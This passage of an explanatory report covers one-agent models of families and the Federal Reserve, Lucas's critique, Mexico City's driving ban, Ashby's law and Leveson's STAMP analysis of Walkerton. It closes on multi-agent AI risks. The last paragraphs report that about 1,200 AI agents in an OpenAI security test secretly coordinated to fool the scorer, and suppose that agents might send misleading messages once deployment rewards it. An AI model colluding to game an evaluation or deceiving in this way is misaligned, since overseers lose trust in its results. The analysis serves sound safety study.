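The two descriptions make different predictions if something other than a tax changes. Suppose that, before any tax, South builds a sea wall that protects its citizens completely, so its D/B falls from 0.5 to 0. The rule fitted to taxes would predict no change, because taxes haven't changed. The one-agent model, once it includes the wall, predicts that South will pollute 3 and North 2.33. If that prediction were correct, it would be much better evidence for the one-agent model than another correct prediction about taxes.

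The preferences were also invented. Real citizens may not know how much pollution harms them, and their governments don't recalculate an equilibrium after every tax. Jørgensen and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept and say they put simplicity before realism.

### Families as single consumers

Economists have tested one-agent models on real groups for decades, most often on families. If a couple acts as a single consumer, only their total income affects what they buy, so it shouldn't matter which partner receives the money. *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (Lundberg, Pollak and Wales, 1997) tested this using a British policy change that transferred a substantial child allowance to wives in the late 1970s. Later work on the same change found that spending shifted towards mothers and children and away from fathers. Married couples without children showed no similar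 shift.

This was a real intervention, and a single consumer would not have responded to it. The families' response is therefore good evidence against the one-agent model of those families. They may still have acted in an orderly way that a different model would predict well.

Chiappori and Ekeland (2011) review such a model in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics*. It assumes that the members of a household may want different things but never settle for an arrangement if another would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Their purchases then depend on how much weight each member's wishes carry. The household behaves exactly like a single decision-maker if these weights stay constant, but generally doesn't if they change with prices or incomes.

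The two models make different predictions about how purchases respond to prices. If a consumer has fixed preferences, and we give her enough money to make up for each price rise, adding a penny to the price of tea will change how much coffee she buys by exactly as much as adding a penny to the price of coffee changes how much tea she buys. A couple's purchases can depart from this symmetry, but only in a limited way, because all the departures come from shifts in a single balance of power between them. A larger household's purchases can depart from it in more ways.

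Chiappori and Ekeland report that several tests strongly rejected the symmetry for families of two or more people but did not reject it for people living alone. The results for single people suggest that the symmetry doesn't fail merely because the data are poor or because nobody is perfectly rational. For couples, the tests did not reject the limited departure from symmetry that the bargaining model predicts. This is somewhat weaker support for that model, because a model that allows more patterns is harder to reject.

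A one-agent model can predict a group well and still mislead people about what is good for the group's members. Chiappori and Ekeland cite examples in which a reform makes the imaginary single consumer better off but every real person in the economy worse off.

### A committee with a powerful chair

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States, resembles a firm more than a family does. Its chair proposes a rate, and the committee has always adopted the proposal, although some members dissent in about a third of meetings. An outsider who looked only at the votes might conclude that the chair is the only agent who matters.

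Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2020), in *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair*, argue that the proposals pass because the chair designs them to pass. Suppose the present rate is 5%, the chair wants 4%, and the median member wants 4.75% and dislikes a rate above that as much as one equally far below it. If the chair alone could make proposals, she would propose 4.5%, the lowest rate the median member likes as much as 5%. If the present rate were 4.75%, the median member would reject any change. So the committee can set different rates on different occasions even if no member's preferred rate has changed.

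In the full model, the median member may also get to make counter-proposals. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia fitted it to the committee's decisions from October 1974 to December 2008, and compared it with a "dictator" model in which the committee does what the chair wants, except that it makes no small changes. The model in which the chair shares power fitted better over the whole period and under each of the five chairs. They also found no support for versions in which either the chair or the median member held nearly all the power to make proposals.

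This comparison is stronger than the pollution study's because both models are plausible and respond to events. Its main limitation is that the chair's preferences are only one way to represent the committee's. *Monetary Policy by Committee* (Riboni and Ruge-Murcia, 2010) considered four possible decision rules, including one in which the median member decides. A model of a single agent who is generally reluctant to change rates could also fit better than the model of a dictator who ignores only small differences.

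Both 2020 models assume that a rise in inflation increases every member's preferred rate by the same amount. An outsider can therefore treat the committee as one agent when predicting only which way it will lean after inflation rises. Who proposes and who votes matter more for predicting how far the rate will move, or whether it will move at a particular meeting.

### A stronger test for the delivery firm

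A better test of the delivery firm would fit three models to the same records: one with a single agent, one with several members who bargain, and one with a rule that doesn't refer to goals. Researchers would write down each model's predictions before a kind of change that the records didn't include. None of the studies of families, the central bank or the simulated countries does all of this, and none covers a group of people and programs.

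Two changes would be especially informative. First, the council could charge the firm for every van that used the street with the school. This would make that street more expensive to use, so a model in which the firm wants cheap deliveries should predict how many vans it will move elsewhere, while a rule fitted to years without a charge would have no data on how the firm responds to one. Second, the firm could let dispatchers rather than managers decide what counts as a good route, with no change in prices, customers or roads. A firm that was one agent would keep the same routes, so if they changed, the one-agent model would have failed in the same way as it did for British families.

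## Controlling a system whose parts respond to being controlled

A council officer who can predict what the delivery firm will do still has to choose how to change it. To slow the vans outside the school, she could ask for a correction to the routing program, charge the firm, or change the rules for every delivery firm in the city, depending on why the vans are going too fast.

Suppose the program's map gives the speed limit on the school's street as 50 kilometres an hour when it is really 30, so drivers can't legally keep to their timetables. The cause is then a faulty tool, and people control tools by repairing, redesigning or withdrawing them. Here a programmer can correct the map in a minute. Fining the firm would take longer to solve the problem, because the program has no input for fines and the firm would keep paying until somebody found the error.

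Now suppose the map is right, and the managers put up with speeding because it lowers the cost per parcel. The council can still withdraw something, such as the firm's parking permits, but with an agent it can also use incentives, information and bargaining, none of which would affect a map. The officer could charge the firm for each speeding van, tell the managers that parents have started filming the street, or offer an early loading bay in return for a promise to stay away at school hours.

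If the cause is competition among ten firms, no single manager can do much. On the earlier figures, a firm that slows down alone loses 800 of its 1,000 parcels a day, which costs it £400 at a profit of 50 pence a parcel. A charge of less than £400 a day therefore won't slow it down, and a larger one mostly moves the parcels to faster rivals. If all ten firms slowed down together, none would lose parcels to the others. The remedy for an undirected process is therefore to change the rules by which its parts interact, as the exchange did in 2010 when it halted trading for five seconds.

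| Cause of the speeding | Correct this firm's program | Charge this firm | Enforce the limit on every firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong limit on the map | Vans slow down | Firm pays until somebody finds the error | Vans slow down and run late until somebody finds the error |
| Managers want cheaper deliveries | Managers press the drivers in another way | Vans slow down if the charge exceeds the saving | Vans slow down if the fines exceed the saving |
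| Competition among ten firms | Firm loses parcels to faster rivals | Firm pays, or slows down and loses parcels | All the vans slow down |

Enforcing the limit everywhere works reasonably well whatever the cause, so a council with enough cameras might not need to find out what it is. But an officer who can afford only one cheap remedy has to know which cause she is dealing with.

Principal–agent theory, from economics, covers the managers' row. In it, a principal delegates a task to an agent with different incentives and information. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, apply the theory to algorithms, with people as the principals. They think a program has more agency when its designers specify less about how it should reach a goal, when it affects the world more directly, when it acts more as if it had been built to achieve a measurable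 objective, and when it plans further ahead. A factory robot may run for weeks without an operator and still not be an agent on their account, because its actions affect only the product it is making, so repair is enough to control it.

Redesigning a program and changing its incentives can be the same act. An engineer who changes what earns a program a high score has redesigned it. If the program keeps searching for ways to score well, she has also changed its incentives and has to consider how it will respond.

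A system also needs certain capacities before an incentive can affect it. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) lists seven dimensions of agency, which systems can have to different degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A charge for using the school's street will change a system's choices only if the system can represent the charge, expect to pay it and choose a route accordingly. The managers can do all this, but the program can't until somebody adds the charge to its data.

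### Lucas's critique

The firm's past behaviour is a less reliable guide to the right charge than the officer might think. The speed limit doesn't affect a van's braking distance at 50 kilometres an hour, but it does affect how many drivers do 50. That number may also depend on what drivers think the council will do next.

The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), made this objection to the statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. In simplified form, the models looked like this:

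next state of the economy = F(present state, policy, θ, chance)

Here θ is a list of numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as the share of extra income that people spend. To compare two policies, they put each into the formula and kept θ the same. Lucas thought that everything economists knew about how people make decisions over time counted against this. His argument goes:

1. The structure of such a model consists of people's best rules for making decisions.
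2. The best rule for a person changes when there is a change in the pattern of the things that matter to her, such as prices or taxes.
3. So any change in policy will systematically change the structure of the model.

One of his examples concerns inflation and output. Producers see the price of their own goods before they learn what has happened to prices in general. If a price rises faster than they expected, they can't tell whether their goods have become more valuable or everything has gone up, so they assume a bit of both and produce somewhat more. In Lucas's model this gives:

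output above trend = β × τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (inflation − expected inflation)

β measures how strongly producers respond when they think their own goods have become relatively dearer. τ² is how much prices vary between markets, and σ² is how unpredictable the general price level is.

Suppose β, τ² and σ² are all 1 and people expect inflation of 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output will be ½ × 2 = 1% above trend. An economist with records of many such years will find that two extra points of inflation consistently go with 1% more output. The government then aims for 4% every year. Once people expect 4%, the last bracket is zero and output returns to trend, even though inflation stays at 4%. If the new policy also made prices harder to predict, so that σ² rose to 3, the fraction would fall from ½ to ¼ and even a surprise would have half its former effect.

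The economist's pattern was real and would have given good forecasts as long as the policy stayed the same. Lucas grants that the models of his day forecast the next few quarters well, partly because forecasters kept re-estimating them, but he argues that this success is no evidence that the models can be used to compare policies.

He thought the effects of a policy could still be predicted, and proposed treating θ as depending on the policy *rule* and estimating how it varies from one rule to another. That might work if the government discusses its rules and people understand them, but it won't work for a series of unannounced decisions, because an outsider can't tell what people make of them. He wrote that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

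The argument helps locate possible changes in θ but not estimate their size. Some may be too small to matter, and Lucas expects people to adapt slowly in most cases. Keynesian economists who tried to measure the shifts generally attributed the unemployment and inflation of the 1970s to other causes. People probably don't all follow the best possible rule, but the argument doesn't require them to, because if they adjust at all, a number that depends on their habits may change when policy does.

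### A day without a car

In November 1989 Mexico City introduced Hoy No Circula (roughly "this one doesn't run today"), which banned most cars from the roads one weekday a week. The last digit of a car's number plate determined the day. If people had changed nothing else about their driving, weekday driving by the restricted cars would have fallen by a fifth.

In *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City*, Davis (2008) used readings from the city's monitoring stations to test whether the driving ban had reduced pollution. He used a regression discontinuity design, which fits a smooth trend through the readings and checks for a sudden jump on the date the ban began. Weather and the economy usually change gradually, so a jump on that date would probably be due to the ban. He found no evidence that the air had improved, whichever pollutant he looked at and however he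 set up the calculation.

Davis also found signs that the number of vehicles in circulation had gone up. That would explain the result, because a household with two cars whose plates end in different digits can drive every day, and the second car is likely to be old and polluting. He applied the same method to annual vehicle registrations and estimated a jump of about 21% (0.189 in their natural logarithm).

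The evidence for the second car is weak, though the story fits Lucas's argument well. Guerra and Reyes (2021), in *Who drives, where, and when?*, point out that the estimate rests on 30 annual figures, and that registrations began growing faster in 1986, three years before the ban. They also reran the calculation for places that had no ban.

| Place | Estimated jump in the logarithm | As a percentage |
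|---|---|---|
| Mexico City | 0.198 | 22% |
| Aguascalientes | 0.186 | 20% |
| Querétaro | 0.166 | 18% |
| Puebla | 0.160 | 17% |
| All of Mexico | 0.164 | 18% |

People in Aguascalientes, hundreds of kilometres away, had no reason to buy a second car because of a rule in the capital. A more likely cause was the end of a long recession. Mexico City's jump is only about 3% larger than the national one, and by Guerra and Reyes's most cautious method even the full 22% isn't clearly different from zero.

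The idea that households bought a second car to get around the ban is older than Davis's study. Eskeland and Feyzioglu (1997) fitted a model of petrol consumption to the years before the ban and found that people bought more petrol after it began than the model predicted. According to Guerra and Reyes, the model's only measure of prosperity was the number of international phone calls, and Davis later found little change in petrol sales. Eskeland and Feyzioglu also modelled which households would buy or sell a car. This model predicted that slightly more households would sell a car than buy another, but they set the result aside, partly because most observers believed the opposite.

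That prediction is as sensible as the popular one. Someone who wants to drive every day has a reason to buy a second car, but the ban also makes a car less useful, which is a reason not to own one. Both predictions treat drivers as agents, so that assumption doesn't settle which response will be more common. Guerra and Reyes found 145 academic papers that mention the second-car explanation and only nine that test it, which suggests that people can accept a plausible account of motives in place of evidence for a long time.

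None of this restores the missing fifth. Davis's result on air quality uses different data from his result on registrations, and drivers had other ways around the ban. They could move trips to another day, keep to streets with few police, or buy a newer car that the rules exempt. By the time Guerra and Reyes did their research, about two thirds of the vehicles on the road were exempt, and wealthier residents were more likely to drive them.

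The air quality result is disputed. Salas revisited Davis's question in *Evaluating Public Policies with High Frequency Data* and found that reasonable changes in the method could reverse the answer. In his estimates, pollution fell by 12 to 18% in the first months and then gradually rose again. If he is right, Mexico City is an even better example of Lucas's point, since a government that measured the effect in the first winter would have expected far too much from the policy. However, it is harder to attribute the later rise to drivers' adjustments than the early fall to the ban, because other things had more time to change.

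Other cities don't all repeat the pattern. Of the 40 papers on pollution or congestion that Guerra and Reyes reviewed, 20 found that such bans helped, nine found no effect or the reverse, and 11 had mixed results. Several of the favourable studies used data from Beijing, where many drivers avoid plates ending in 4 because the word sounds like "death". When the ban covers that digit, only about 14% of cars are off the road, against about 21% on other days, and researchers found more congestion on the days with fewer cars banned. This is good evidence of what banning more cars does on a given day, but it can't show whether the ban led people to buy more cars, because the comparison holds fixed the cars they already own. Buying another car would have been difficult in Beijing anyway, since nobody can buy one there without winning a lottery with low odds.

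The lottery closes one way around the ban. Mexico City tried to close another in 2008 by extending its ban to Saturdays. Pacific Standard's *Driving Restrictions Haven’t Cleared Mexico City’s Air* reports that Davis checked air-quality readings from 29 stations and found no clear improvement. Resources' *Driving Restriction and Air Quality in Mexico City* recommends tighter emissions standards and stricter inspections instead. These measures act on the tool rather than the driver. A catalytic converter works the same whether or not its owner resents the regulation, though the owner may respond to the price of new cars by keeping an old one longer.

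### What a regulator has to match

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, studied what control requires in general. His law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), concerns how many different responses a regulator needs.

Suppose nine different things can go wrong on a delivery morning and the dispatcher has three possible responses. Suppose also that each response leads to a different result for each kind of trouble. However she matches responses to troubles, she must use at least one response for three or more troubles, and so there will be at least three different results. In general:

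number of different results ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

To get the same result every morning, such as all parcels delivered by six, she needs nine responses. People often summarize this as "only variety can absorb variety."

A council with three officers may be able to control a firm with forty vans, even though the law seems to rule this out. The law assumes that no response has the same result for two kinds of trouble, and many useful measures don't fit that assumption. A speed bump slows a van whether its driver is late, bored or following orders. The cameras in the right-hand column of the first table are appealing for the same reason.

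The law also takes the list of disturbances as given. That is usually reasonable for a tool or the weather, since countermeasures against a flooded loading bay don't prompt it to delay the vans in some other way. But a firm that wants cheap deliveries may respond to each new measure with something that wasn't on the list. The officer then learns little from counting her own responses unless she can guess what the firm will do.

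That suggests she needs a model of the firm, and a well-known theorem seems to prove it. In their 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Roger Conant and Ashby measure how good a regulator is by the entropy, or unpredictability, of the results. Entropy is zero if the result is always the same.

Suppose the tunnel is closed on half of all mornings. On those mornings the vans are on time if they take the bridge and late if they take the ring road. On other mornings they are always on time. If the dispatcher tosses a coin whenever the tunnel is closed, the vans are late on a quarter of all mornings, and the entropy of the result is about 0.81 bits. If she always picks the bridge, it is zero. More generally, if a regulator's responses to the same state lead to different results, it could always lower the entropy by giving up one of those responses. So the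 best regulators only use responses that lead to the same result in a given state, and the simplest of them has one response per state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system, because the system's state determines its response.

This is much less than the title suggests. The dispatcher's "model" is just a rule to take the bridge if the tunnel is closed and the tunnel otherwise. The rule could be printed on a card, which doesn't predict anything or have goals. The proof also applies only to the simplest of the best regulators, so others may be more complicated. And low entropy doesn't guarantee a good result, because the entropy would also be zero if the vans were late every morning.

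The theorem takes the probability of each state as fixed, which is an important limit for the council. The dispatcher's plan for a tunnel closure doesn't make closures more likely. But if the officer's rule is to send a traffic warden whenever vans are on the school's street, the vans may start to come at lunchtime, when the warden is away. The states the officer responds to then depend on her rule, as θ did in Lucas's argument.

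The theorem does not require her model to represent the firm's goals. Her model could be a table, made by trying a dozen rules and recording where the vans go under each. Lucas's proposal to estimate θ for different rules comes close to this. The table would not help with a kind of rule she had never tried, just as the rule fitted to past pollution taxes did not help with a sea wall. If she knows that the managers want cheap deliveries, she can at least guess where the vans will go under a new rule, though the second-car story shows that she should check the guess.

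### Leveson's control loops

Safety engineers have a method that doesn't require sorting the parts of a system into tools and agents. It is the strongest practical challenge to the distinction because people use it on real accidents. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). She sees an accident as a failure of control rather than the end of a chain of broken parts and human errors.

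An analyst starts from the constraints the system should have maintained, for example that nobody should receive contaminated drinking water. She then draws every controller that helps to maintain them, from the legislature down to an automatic valve, with arrows for instructions going down and feedback coming up. For each controller, she asks whether it failed to act when it should have, acted when it shouldn't, acted at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or too late. Then she asks why. Part of the answer is usually the controller's "process model", meaning what it treats as true of the thing it controls. This may be a single temperature for a thermostat, but it covers much more for a plant manager.

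Leveson, Daouk and colleagues used the method, abbreviated STAMP, to analyze a disaster in Walkerton, Ontario, in *Applying STAMP in Accident Analysis* (2003). In May 2000, heavy rain washed bacteria from manure into a shallow well that supplied the town. About 2,300 people fell ill and seven died. The men who ran the waterworks had used too little chlorine and had recorded chlorine levels they hadn't measured. When a laboratory found the bacteria, the manager kept the result from the local health unit and assured its staff that the water was fine.

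Besides the manager's own mistakes, the control diagram shows the feedback that was missing around him. The well had no continuous chlorine monitor that could have raised an alarm. In 1996 the province had stopped testing water for towns in its own laboratories, and it hadn't required the private laboratories that took over to report bad results to the authorities. So the town's laboratory sent its findings only to the waterworks. Budget cuts at the environment ministry had also weakened its inspections. A different manager with the same training might well have made similar mistakes, and the ministry would have been just as slow to hear about them.

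This is an advantage over a method that starts by looking for an agent. An investigator who first sorted people from equipment might look for motives among the people and faults in the equipment, and miss a reporting rule that nobody had written. For the same reason, the method also works for processes that nobody directs. No one in the province aimed to poison a town, but several organizations each saved some money, and the diagram shows what those savings had in common.

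A thermostat has a process model, so saying that a part has one does not by itself describe it as an agent. Leveson also adopts conditions for control from Ashby, including that a controller must have a goal, but a thermostat meets that condition too if keeping a room at 20° counts as a goal. And many errors have the same remedy in a person and a device. The waterworks staff, who believed that the untreated water was safe and drank it themselves, needed correcting, as would a sensor with a wrong setting.

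The manager's false assurance to the health unit, however, could not have been fixed the way a broken gauge can, although the diagram would show both as feedback channels carrying false information. Replacing a gauge repairs the channel. Replacing the manager's forms, or asking him to fill them in more often, would have produced more false forms, because he chose what to report based on what he expected the health unit to do. A channel that bypassed him would have helped, such as a rule that laboratories must inform the health unit directly. To see that this remedy is better, an analyst has to know that the manager had something to hide and would act on it. This describes him as an agent in the sense used throughout this report, because he would have said something else if he had expected a different effect.

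Leveson could answer that her method already covers each controller's circumstances and pressures, and why its actions seemed right at the time. That is true, and good analyses made with the method include this information. So the method shows that an investigator doesn't need to sort tools from agents before she maps a system, and may do better if she doesn't. But when she chooses between two ways of repairing the same connection on the diagram, she has to ask whether whatever is at the other end will respond to the repair.

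### Several AI agents in one organisation

Companies now have to ask this about software. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) is about organisations that run several AI agents built on language models and control how all of them are set up. For example, one agent might process new employees, another give them computer accounts and a third put them on the payroll. Reid and colleagues warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", and describe six ways such a collection can fail. The examples below apply these to the delivery firm.

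| Failure | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent's mistake passes to others, which build on it | A misread address becomes a wrong route, then a wrong refund |
| Communication failures | Agents misread or lose information, or get stuck in a loop | Two agents keep handing the same complaint back to each other |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models have the same weak spots | Every agent misreads the same unusual date format |
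| Conformity bias | Agents back up one another's errors instead of checking them | A checking agent approves a route because three others have |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent makes wrong assumptions about what others know, want or will do | The routing agent assumes the customer agent knows about a closed bridge |
| Mixed motives | Agents each do what suits their own objective, and the total result is worse | One agent promises early deliveries to please customers, another delays vans to fill them |

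The monoculture matters because copies of one model can make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents check each order and each misses 10% of the faulty ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of the faulty orders (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three may miss the same 10%, in which case the second and third checks add nothing.

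Most of these failures need the kind of fix a tool would need, such as a clearer message format or a different model for the checking agent. Mixed motives are closer to the race between the ten delivery firms, but the large difference is that one owner sets all the objectives. The owner can score both agents on whether parcels arrive when promised, which no council can do with ten rival firms. Deficient theory of mind is relevant to the question about Ashby's regulators, because the agents themselves need some model of what the others are trying to do.

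When Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans", they mean that it produces output people would associate with planning if a person had produced it. They do not claim that any of these programs thinks as people do. Their definition is enough for choosing a remedy, just as Dennett's chess player could predict the computer without settling what it really believed.

They recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing the harm that a failure could do. Since no single test is very reliable, they would also compare the agents with a suitable baseline, study data from their actual use and have people attack the system to find its weaknesses. This is sensible, but Lucas's problem applies too. Each new stage changes the agents' circumstances, and they may respond to that. An agent that never sends misleading messages in a simulation where they wouldn't help it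 may send them at a later stage where they would. Small steps help because the company can check several times how behaviour changes with the rules, instead of measuring it once under rules that it is about to drop.

The report focuses more on agents that aren't capable enough than on agents that deceive. That was a reasonable choice for most organisations in July 2025. A year later, OpenAI controlled the set-up of every agent in its cyber-security test, and about 1,200 of them still found a way to exchange messages and work together to fool the scorer. Someone who blamed poor communication would have given the agents better channels and clearer roles. That is the right remedy for agents that are mixing up an order of parcels, but these agents would have used it to cheat more efficiently.
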